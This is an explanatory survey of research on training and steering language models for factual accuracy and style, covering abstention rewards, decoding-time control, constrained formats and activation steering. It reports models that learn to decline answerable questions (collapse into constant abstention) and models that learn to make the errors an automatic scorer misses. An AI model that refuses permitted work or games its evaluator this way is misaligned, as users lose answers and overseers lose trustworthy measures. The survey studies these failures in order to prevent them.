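Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives average percentages over all four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Tuning, one of the comparison methods, changes a question's target answer to "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers is right, and then trains the model to imitate the target answers.

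| Training | No documents: right / wrong / declined | With documents: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| TruthRL's three-valued reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

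The two-valued reward gave the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL cut errors by more than half both with and without documents. Without documents, it did so almost entirely by replacing errors with abstentions. With documents, the model also answered more questions correctly. On a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

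A higher reward for abstaining raises the confidence a model needs before it should answer. If abstaining earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected score when *p*, the probability of being correct, exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. The threshold is therefore 25% for a reward of −0.5, 50% for 0 and 75% for 0.5. On CRAG with documents, models trained with these rewards abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and gave wrong answers to 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%.

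Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives abstention no points. If the test gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with a reward of 0 would score 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how bad an unanswered question is for the user.

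### The loss of refusals under reasoning training

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to problems that all have a solution, so the models are never rewarded for declining to answer. To test the consequences, Shi, Zhao and Song built a set of mathematics problems with missing or ambiguous information for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). For example, a problem might give a train's speed and ask when it arrives, without stating the distance.

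Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning could reduce models' refusal rates by more than 80%, leading them to give confident invented answers instead. When Shi and colleagues made 10% of the training data unanswerable, the models regained much of their refusal behaviour and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. Nobody could answer these altered problems as written, but a model with more knowledge could answer the CRAG questions that the TruthRL model declined. Training a model to decline one of these kinds of question may therefore not be enough to teach it to decline the other.

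### Collapse into constant abstention

A penalty for errors can also make a model decline too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training with such a penalty drives a model towards declining everything, including questions it could answer.

Suppose 30% of the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and 70% are hard, with a 20% chance. A correct answer scores 1, an error scores −1, and declining scores 0. Answering an easy question then scores 0.8 on average, and answering a hard one scores −0.6. Answering everything scores 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.18 per question, and declining everything scores 0. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per question.

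If the model could adjust its willingness to answer each question separately, it would approach the best policy. But the decision depends partly on features that all questions share, so learning not to answer hard questions also makes the model less willing to answer easy ones. As it answers fewer questions, its average reward rises from −0.18 towards 0, which looks like improvement on a graph.

The model then has difficulty recovering. Let a be its probability of answering, q its chance of being right and L the penalty for an error. Training changes the tendency to answer, v, in proportion to

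a(1 − a) × [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)]

The square brackets contain the average gain from answering and the pull back towards the reference model, whose tendency to answer is v₀. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The penalty that normally keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour therefore weakens when the model rarely answers, which is when the penalty is needed.

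Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using training questions chosen to meet the conditions of the proof. The model's first token had to signal either an answer or a refusal. The model with 1.5 billion weights was tested on 500 separate questions that it usually got right, and its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability of answering stayed at 100%, which is good evidence that those questions caused the collapse. In a single run, a model with seven billion weights also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

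GRPO adds another problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of eight replies with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. A penalty of 9 should make the model answer only when it is at least 90% confident, but once answers are rare, GRPO moves that threshold to 50%.

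As a repair, Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence, c. Developers apply a threshold only when they deploy it, and the system then declines whenever c is too low. The training reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is greater than 1. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but it isn't enough alone. A model with a 40% chance of being right and 40% confidence would earn 0.76 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 1. With α = 2, the totals are 1.56 for the real attempt and 1 for the deliberate error.

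In the smaller model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its activations with a simple classifier, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. They also did not test refusals that did not begin with a fixed token.

TruthRL did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that the model may not have lost points by answering every training question, especially when it had documents. The test results only partly support this explanation. Without documents, the untrained Llama model got more CRAG questions wrong than right, yet after training it still answered 55% of them. The predicted collapse requires a negative average score, but such a score evidently does not guarantee it.

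Another team, Gao, Huang and colleagues, did see a collapse with TruthRL's reward in *KARL* (2026). When they trained on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, with batches of 64, the model soon abstained every time. All replies in a group then received the same reward, so learning stopped. They traced the collapse to the many early groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always received the higher reward.

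### Where a model's knowledge ends

Two methods from 2026 are designed to keep a model from abstaining too often. They use each group of replies to estimate whether the model can answer the question. KARL treats a question as answerable if at least one reply in the group is correct. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns −1. Abstaining earns −1 if the question counts as answerable and 1 if it doesn't.

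Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, instead use the share of attempted answers that are correct, p̂. They keep TruthRL's rewards but add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. The adjustment is positive when fewer than half the attempts are right and negative when more than half are. For a group of eight replies, two of them abstentions, the rules give each abstention these advantages:

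| Correct / wrong / abstaining | TruthRL | KARL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 6 / 2 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| 1 / 5 / 2 | +0.71 | −0.38 | +1.37 |
| 5 / 1 / 2 | −0.71 | −1.29 | −1.37 |

When the model is occasionally right, KARL encourages it to answer and TIAR encourages it to abstain. One lucky guess in a group of attempts is enough for KARL to discourage abstention, so its boundary between answering and abstaining depends on the size of the group. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, a group of 8 contains a correct one 57% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 81% of the time.

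KARL also divides training into two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer don't train the model to abstain. The other half use KARL's own reward, as do all questions in the second stage. When Gao and colleagues used the 1-or-0 reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned to.

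On NaturalQuestions, KARL gave more correct answers than TruthRL's reward, but also more errors:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
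| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a score that penalises heavy abstention. If the score is instead right answers minus wrong ones, KARL still leads for Llama (26.0 to 23.4), but TruthRL's reward leads for Qwen (6.8 to 2.1). KARL clearly preserves more correct answers, but whether it is better overall depends on how serious an error is.

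The evidence for TIAR is weaker and does not establish that it is better than TruthRL. Pan and colleagues report that TIAR outperformed TruthRL on only 17 of 31 question sets at recognising when to abstain, and most differences between the two methods were small. They trained each model once, on 656 questions. The language model that judged the answers had matched human annotators only 82.3% of the time in an earlier validation.

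All these methods set the reward for abstention question by question, but a model can also get a fact wrong in the middle of a longer answer even though it states the fact correctly when asked about it separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, examined two small Qwen models' reasoning on 2,500 problems. A larger model located factual errors and rewrote each one as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations, the small model answered that question correctly. Hu and colleagues therefore reward individual reasoning steps that agree with the model's other attempts. With this method, one small model scored 52.4% on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, only slightly above the 51.1% it scored with ordinary GRPO.

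### Using the same scorer for training and testing

Many of these experiments use the same kind of scorer to train a model and to test it. Tian and colleagues used FActScore for both, and the KARL and TIAR teams each used one language model as the judge in both stages. A high test score then shows that training worked as intended, but not how much of the gain reflects better accuracy.

Suppose two biographies each have eight true claims and two false ones, but the scorer misses one of the false claims in the first biography. The first scores 90% and the second 80%, so training favours the first although it is no more accurate. Over thousands of pairs, a model can learn to make the kinds of error that the scorer misses. A test with the same scorer would count those errors as correct, even on new questions.

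Using a different judge can help check a result. Wei and colleagues had three language models from different developers mark TruthRL's answers to CRAG. The models marked 18.2% to 20.2% of the answers as wrong, so the result does not depend much on which of the three judges is used, although they could share some mistakes.

Tian and colleagues also paid people to check replies from Llama-1-7B. On biographies, the checkers found a gain of 26.4 percentage points over imitation alone, close to FActScore's 25.2. On medical questions, they found a gain of 17.6 points, compared with FActScore's 27.2, so the improvement was real but the automatic score exaggerated it. The checkers used the same Wikipedia articles as the scorer, so they could not tell whether training had also taught the model to repeat Wikipedia's mistakes.

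## Experiments with prompts and word choice

Training a model takes data, computing power and access to its weights, which most users of a commercial model do not have. But anyone can change the prompt, and software with access to the model's token scores can change how decoding selects tokens. Neither approach alters the weights, so a user can apply it to one request and not the next.

### Instructions and worked examples

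Every token's probability depends on all the text before it, so anything in the prompt can shift the probabilities of the reply. A worked example shifts them by setting up a pattern. Given the prompt "Informal: gotta go. Formal: I must leave. Informal: no worries. Formal:", a base model is likely to continue with something like "That is quite all right", because a formal sentence fits the pattern. An instruction such as "Rewrite this formally" is shorter, but it works much better on a model that has been fine-tuned to follow instructions, as InstructGPT was.

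Liang and colleagues distinguish explicit control, where someone states the property they want, from implicit control, where the text must meet standards not stated in the request, such as not being abusive. Users' prompts mostly provide explicit control. For implicit control, developers need a method that works whatever the user types, which is one reason so many of the experiments below concern toxic language.

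### Learned prefixes

Finding a good prompt by hand is a matter of trial and error. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, replaced the search for words with training. A model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, and only certain lists correspond to real tokens. Li and Liang placed a short series of trainable lists, called a prefix, before the input and kept the model's own weights fixed. Training then adjusts the prefix to make the desired output y as probable as possible for each input x, by maximising

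ln P(y | prefix, x) = Σ ln P(yᵢ | prefix, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The model processes the prefix as if it were made of "virtual tokens", although the prefix's numbers need not match any real word. A prefix has about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights, so for a model with a billion weights, each new task requires storing about a million numbers instead of another full copy of the model.

Li and Liang used prefixes to make GPT-2 describe the contents of tables and to make BART, another language model, write summaries. With all the training data, prefixes did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. They did better than fine-tuning when there was little data, and on topics absent from the training examples. When data are scarce, however, learned prefixes are more sensitive to their starting values than prompts made of real words, according to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey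 of prompting methods.

### How well people can steer a model with prompts

A user may fail to get the desired text because the model cannot write it or because the user cannot find a prompt that produces it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. If each output has a value to the user, the total shortfall is

(best possible output − best output the model can produce) + (best output the model can produce − output the user gets)

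The second bracket measures how hard the model is to steer. To isolate it, Vafa and colleagues used the model's own outputs as goals, which makes the first bracket zero. They had each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone. Participants saw the original and rewritten headlines and had five attempts to make the same model turn the first into the second. Their prompts could use words from the original headline but not from the goal. The study had 62 participants and 118 goal headlines, and other people rated the results.

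Raters said they would be "very satisfied" with only about 18% of the headlines. In 47% of comparisons, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, they judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first, so revising the prompt did no better than chance. The figure ranged from 40% for GPT-4o to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the standard errors for single models were about 6 points.

People could not use words from the goal, so they could not ask for it in the most direct way. Because sampling is random, even the prompt that produced a headline might not produce it again. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people struggle to obtain one particular text by describing it, but weaker evidence that they struggle to control broad properties such as length or politeness.

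In a larger study of ten image generators by the same team, the fifth image was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also had a language model reword each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or the resulting image. The improvement from the first attempt to the best was 52% as large with this blind rewording as it was when people revised the prompts themselves over the same number of attempts. Much of the benefit of revising a prompt may therefore come from having several chances.

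### Steering with a classifier

Several methods developed between 2019 and 2021 control a property of the text by changing the token probabilities directly. One of the earliest, PPLM, uses a small "attribute model" to estimate whether the text has the property. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), the attribute model was either a list of topic words or a classifier with about 100,000 times fewer weights than the language model.

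Before each new token, PPLM calculates how changes to the activations stored from earlier tokens would affect the attribute model's score. It shifts the activations in the direction that raises the score, usually 3 to 10 times, and then computes new token probabilities. PPLM recalculates the shift for every token, unlike later work with steering vectors. With the control set to negative, GPT-2 continued "The potato" with "is a pretty bad idea".

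This procedure can produce activations that score well on the classifier but lead to unnatural text. PPLM therefore penalises large departures from the model's original predictions and blends the new probabilities with the old ones.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, left the activations alone and applied Bayes' rule to one token at a time. For a desired property a,

P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁, …, xᵢ)

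The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The second comes from a classifier that reads the text with that token added. The sign ∝ means that the products must still be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model is writing a formal letter and has to fill the gap in "We … your reply", with these invented figures:

| Next word | Model's probability | Classifier's score for "formal" | Product | New probability |
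|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 15% |
| await | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 55% |
| request | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 30% |

The classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the property, not whether the text so far has it. To train it, Yang and Klein cut labelled texts off at every possible point and used each partial text as an example. The classifier can then favour words that prepare for later ones. In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". It wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable, as the metre required.

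A rule-based checker accepted 44% of FUDGE's couplets, 21% of a fine-tuned model's, and none of PPLM's or the unmodified GPT-2's. It accepted only 45% of Shakespeare's, partly because it did not recognise his pronunciations, so FUDGE's similar score means little.

The topic experiment is more informative because people judged the texts. They considered 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and found FUDGE's slightly more fluent.

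A third experiment shows that stronger control over style can make translations less accurate. Yang and Klein wanted formal English translations of informal Spanish conversations. FUDGE raised the average probability that a translation was formal from 45% to 51%, and overlap with reference translations rose from 17.0 to 18.0 on the standard BLEU scale. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to 96%, but lost so much of the meaning that the overlap fell to 7.9.

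### Steering with other language models

A classifier that scores each candidate token separately would have to run tens of thousands of times for each token generated to cover the whole vocabulary. FUDGE needs less computation because it uses a small classifier and applies it only to the model's 200 most likely tokens.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found another way. They trained a small language model to write under two opposite labels, such as "positive" and "negative", in the manner of the earlier model CTRL. Running it once under each label gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule converts these into the probability that the text belongs to the desired class c instead of its opposite c̄:

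P(c | x₁, …, xₜ) = P(c) P(x₁, …, xₜ | c) ÷ [P(c) P(x₁, …, xₜ | c) + P(c̄) P(x₁, …, xₜ | c̄)]

Suppose the text so far fits both labels equally well, and a candidate token has a probability of 2% under "positive" and 0.5% under "negative". With that token added, the text has a 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, chance of being positive. GeDi raises this figure to a power, which strengthens the control, and multiplies the result by the large model's probability for the token.

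The comparison also cancels out what the two labels have in common. Krause and colleagues trained their sentiment model on film reviews, and when it wrote by itself, it tended to turn any subject into a film review. But words such as "cinematic" are likely under both labels, so GeDi's comparison does little to raise their probability.

DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, omits the step of estimating a class. It uses an "expert" model fine-tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on undesirable text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores that the main model, the expert and the anti-expert give to each token, the new probabilities are

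softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), which is proportional to P × (P⁺/P⁻)^α

The number α sets the strength of the control. Suppose the main model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to "idiot", "artist" and "engineer" after "My neighbour is an". The expert gives 20%, 40% and 40%, and the anti-expert gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The ratios P⁺/P⁻ are 1/3, 2 and 2. The probability of "idiot" falls to 14% with α = 1 and to 3% with α = 2. To keep the text fluent, DExperts first discards tokens to which the main model gives very low probabilities, so the smaller models cannot make them likely.

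### Toxicity, fluency and speed

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on 10,000 harmless sentence openings (1,000 for PPLM, because it was slow). GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening. Perspective API, an online tool, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The second column below gives the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger version of GPT-2, so a lower figure usually indicates more fluent text.

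| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.334 |

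DExperts reduced toxicity the most of the methods compared, even with small expert models. It took two to three and a half times as long as GPT-2 alone to generate text, whereas PPLM took 270 times as long. FUDGE was not in this comparison, but Yang and Klein reported that it generated a set of 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM needed a few hours.

GeDi's high perplexity conflicts with Krause and colleagues' claim that it made GPT-2 less toxic without harming the quality of its language. Liu and colleagues used a different size of GPT-2 and sampled tokens at random, whereas Krause and colleagues always chose the most likely token and penalised repetition.

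DExperts can also steer a model whose weights are secret. Liu and colleagues applied it to Ada, a version of GPT-3 for which OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. In another test, DExperts matched GeDi's result with only about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text as training data.

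Control was weaker when the prompt's tone opposed the target tone. With neutral prompts, DExperts raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94%. With prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, it reached only 36%. Using only a negative anti-expert with those prompts, it reached 4%, so in this test steering away from a negative tone rarely produced a positive one.

### The overlap between steering and scoring

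In many of these experiments, the classifier that scored the output was closely related to the method being tested. In the sentiment experiment, Liu and colleagues trained their experts on SST-5, a set of film reviews that had also been used to train the scoring classifier. GeDi's models were trained on different reviews, which may have put them at a disadvantage. For the method in the second row of the table, the researchers selected the non-toxic training text with Perspective API, which was then used to score the result. DExperts' experts were trained on comments that people had labelled for a competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. Yang and Klein trained their formality classifier and the classifier that scored its results on different subject areas of the same dataset.

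Such a judge can give good scores for features that the steering method has learned to produce, whether or not readers care about them. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. People rated DExperts' text less toxic than GPT-2's 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, but the table counts the worst of 25 continuations, while people compared single ones, and most single continuations of a harmless opening are harmless anyway.

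*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) reports a clearer discrepancy between human raters and the automatic tool. After strong detoxification, the raters often disagreed with the tool when it still gave a text a high toxicity score. Part of the reason is that such classifiers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or was written by members of racial minorities.

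A model steered by these signals becomes less likely to produce the same text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxification raised perplexity much more on African American English and text that mentions minority identities than on English associated with white speakers. Stronger control widened the gap. Welbl and colleagues also found that detoxified models covered text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects less well.

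Automatic measures of fluency can also give good scores to text that people rate poorly. Yang and Klein tested a simple method that adds a fixed bonus to the scores of topic words. Its text had a perplexity of 33.8, better than the unmodified model's 37.1, but people rated its fluency at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the unmodified model. The method often just repeated the topic words, and repetition makes text predictable even when it reads badly.

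The toxicity results will soon be hard to reproduce because Perspective API, which was used to score them, will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and documents how much researchers came to depend on this one proprietary tool. New methods will need a different scorer, so their results will not be directly comparable with the figures above.

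### Enforcing a format

Some properties need no classifier because a program can check them exactly. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, for example that a date must be four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. At each step, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid string and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a probability of zero. After "1932", the software allows only tokens that begin with a hyphen, no matter how high the model scores a comma.

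If the software blocks every token that would make a valid ending impossible, the finished text must follow the grammar. The main exception is text cut off by a length limit. Programmers use this technique to get output that other software can read, often in JSON, a common format for exchanging data. OpenAI has offered it to developers since 2024.

Like the filters described earlier, a grammar guarantees the form of the output but not its content, so a field called "capital" can contain "Sydney" as readily as "Canberra". A grammar also cannot enforce every property. Yang and Klein point out that an earlier poetry program guaranteed metre and rhyme by never choosing a word that broke the rules. This works because each violation is visible as soon as the word appears, whereas no single word makes a text informal or off topic. Blocking tokens also distorts the relative probabilities of the remaining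 texts, as in the earlier example of the reviews without "bad".

Researchers disagree about whether strict formats make models reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter requirements generally did more harm. On classification tasks, a strict format sometimes helped. One cause of the worse reasoning was the order of the fields, because a model that writes its answer before its explanation can't use the explanation to work out the answer.

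In *Say What You Mean* (2024), Will Kurt disputed the finding. He repeated some of the tests with more closely matched prompts for free and constrained output, and constrained output did as well or better. Kurt wrote the piece for his employer, dottxt, which develops software for constrained output and had an interest in the result. His objection is still sound, because a comparison that changes both the prompt and the format cannot isolate the effect of the format.

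*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) helps to reconcile these results. It proves that a grammar which permits only final answers can limit the problems a model can solve, because the model cannot write out intermediate steps. Banerjee and colleagues let the model reason freely and applied the grammar only to the parts that had to follow it. This raised accuracy on tests of symbolic reasoning by up to 10 percentage points over other methods. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from leaving no room for reasoning, which a developer can avoid by putting a free-text field before the answer.

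### Decoding for accuracy

Other decoding methods aim to make text more accurate. They have no access to outside facts, so each uses some signal in the model's own predictions to estimate which token is more likely to be right.

Factual-nucleus sampling, which Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, reduces randomness as a sentence goes on. The beginning of a sentence can go in many directions, but later words often have to agree with a fact that the beginning has fixed. At the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold for nucleus sampling is

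pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

where p is the starting threshold, λ is a number below 1 and ω is a minimum. The threshold returns to p when a new sentence begins. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold at the sixth token is 0.53. In the earlier example of "The capital of Australia is", that threshold leaves only "Canberra", which has a probability of 60%. Ordinary nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would also keep "Sydney".

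Lee and colleagues had models continue short prompts and checked the results against Wikipedia, for example by looking for names that did not appear in the relevant articles. Factual-nucleus sampling produced fewer such errors than ordinary nucleus sampling, and less repetition than always taking the most likely token. The method can only remove errors caused by the random choice of tokens, so it does not help when the model ranks a false answer first.

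DoLa (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) can change that ranking. It rests on the observation that factual knowledge tends to affect a model's predictions in its later layers. DoLa computes token probabilities from the final layer, q_N, and from an earlier layer, q_M, and scores each token by

ln q_N(x) − ln q_M(x)

It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, and for each new token it picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Suppose the final layer gives "Sydney" 50% and "Canberra" 45%, while the earlier layer gave them 60% and 10%. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 0.83 and 4.5, so "Canberra" has a probability of 84% after rescaling. The method assumes that a token that gains probability between the layers is more likely to be true, which is only a tendency.

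Chuang and colleagues report that DoLa raised the scores of Meta's LLaMA models on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 percentage points. In the comparison on Llama-2-7B described earlier, Tian and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent benefit. DoLa did better than imitation training alone on medical questions but not on biographies. A method that raises scores on a test of common misconceptions therefore does not necessarily make detailed factual writing more accurate.

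Context-aware decoding aims at faithfulness to a supplied document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model both with and without the document, which roughly doubles the work, and combine the two sets of scores:

softmax((1 + α) × z_with − α × z_without)

This is the DExperts formula with only an anti-expert, which here is the model itself without the document. The method strengthens whatever the document has made more likely. In the earlier example, a tourist leaflet wrongly dates the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1923. Suppose that without the leaflet the model gives the correct year, 1932, a probability of 90% and 1923 a probability of 5%, and that with the leaflet it gives them 45% and 50%. With α = 1, the probability of 1923 rises to about 96%, so the model will almost certainly repeat the leaflet's error.

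Shi, Han and colleagues report that the method raised LLaMA's score on an automatic measure of agreement with the source by 14.3% when the model summarized news articles. The method also helped considerably on questions where the document contradicted what the model had learned. It is useful when the document is more reliable than the model's memory, as is often true when a search tool supplies current sources.

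### Token scores and plain prompting in 2026

Most of the experiments on topic, tone and toxicity used GPT-2 or similar models, which could not reliably follow instructions. Current chatbots can, so the practical question is whether also changing token scores improves on a plain-language request alone.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with SWAI, a method that needs no extra training. SWAI first counts how often each token appears in texts with and without the desired property. If the target is text for beginners, a token that is about four times as common in such text gets a score of about ln 4, or 1.4. SWAI then divides each score by its statistical uncertainty so that rare tokens do not dominate. As the model writes, SWAI takes the 100 most likely next tokens and adds 1.5 to the model's scores for the 50 most typical of the target.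 This multiplies their odds relative to the other tokens by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

GPT-4o then judged whether each text had the intended reading level (elementary, intermediate or advanced) or the intended politeness (polite, neutral or impolite). These are the percentages of texts from Llama 3.1 8B that hit their target:

| Method | Reading level | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% |
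| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% |

GPT-4o was not used in the steering, so this test avoids the overlap found in the 2021 experiments. Three human annotators also recognised the intended level in 78% of the elementary texts, 63% of the intermediate ones and 73% of the advanced ones, which supports the result but suggests a smaller effect. When An and colleagues shuffled the token scores and changed nothing else, accuracy on reading levels fell by 28 to 46 percentage points. This is good evidence that the word statistics produced the control, rather than the disturbance itself.

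On toxicity, SWAI's lead over DExperts was small (78.3% to 76.9%), and DExperts had the higher F-score. On reading levels, SWAI's accuracy rose from 65% with a bonus of 1.0 to a peak of 84.5% with 1.5, then declined with larger bonuses. The headline figure is therefore the best of several bonus sizes tried on the same task, which favours SWAI.

The comparison with prompting has a more serious weakness because An and colleagues used base versions of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Their prompts therefore had little chance of working. On reading levels, prompting scored only slightly above the one-in-three rate of guessing, about what one would expect from a base model. The experiment shows that simple word counts can steer such a model, but a fair test of plain prompting would need a model trained to follow instructions.

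## Experiments that change the model's internal activity

The methods in this section change the activations in a model's middle layers, and the remaining layers turn the result into words. Unlike PPLM, most of them compute one fixed direction in advance and add it to the activations whenever the model runs, which takes almost no extra time. They require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights are public.

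### Directions and linear probes

Each layer of GPT-2-XL represents a token by 1,600 activations, which can be treated as a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. The linear representation hypothesis is that some properties of a text correspond to directions in this space. If politeness has such a direction, moving the point along it should make the text more polite without changing its subject.

A linear probe, the kind of classifier that linear semantic control relies on, can find such a direction. Researchers record the activations x for many labelled texts, such as true and false statements, and train a list of weights θ so that

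P(true) = σ(θ · x)

matches the labels as well as possible. As before, σ turns a score into a probability, and θ is the direction. A simpler method takes the average activations for the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones. This is the mean difference.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but later layers may not use that information. To test whether they do, researchers shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

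### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues applied this idea to truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They paired the TruthfulQA questions with their true and false reference answers and ran the resulting 5,918 labelled examples through LLaMA-7B. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which separately gather information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues trained one probe on each head's output at the last token. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of unseen examples correctly.

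They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and left the others alone. For every token the model writes, the method replaces the output z of each chosen head with

z + α s θ

where θ is the truthful direction for that head, s is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. With α = 15, each chosen head moves by 15 standard deviations. The mean difference worked better as a direction than the probe's own weights, and a random direction had almost no effect.

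The table gives TruthfulQA results before and after the intervention for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. The combined score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Truthful | Combined score | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
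| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

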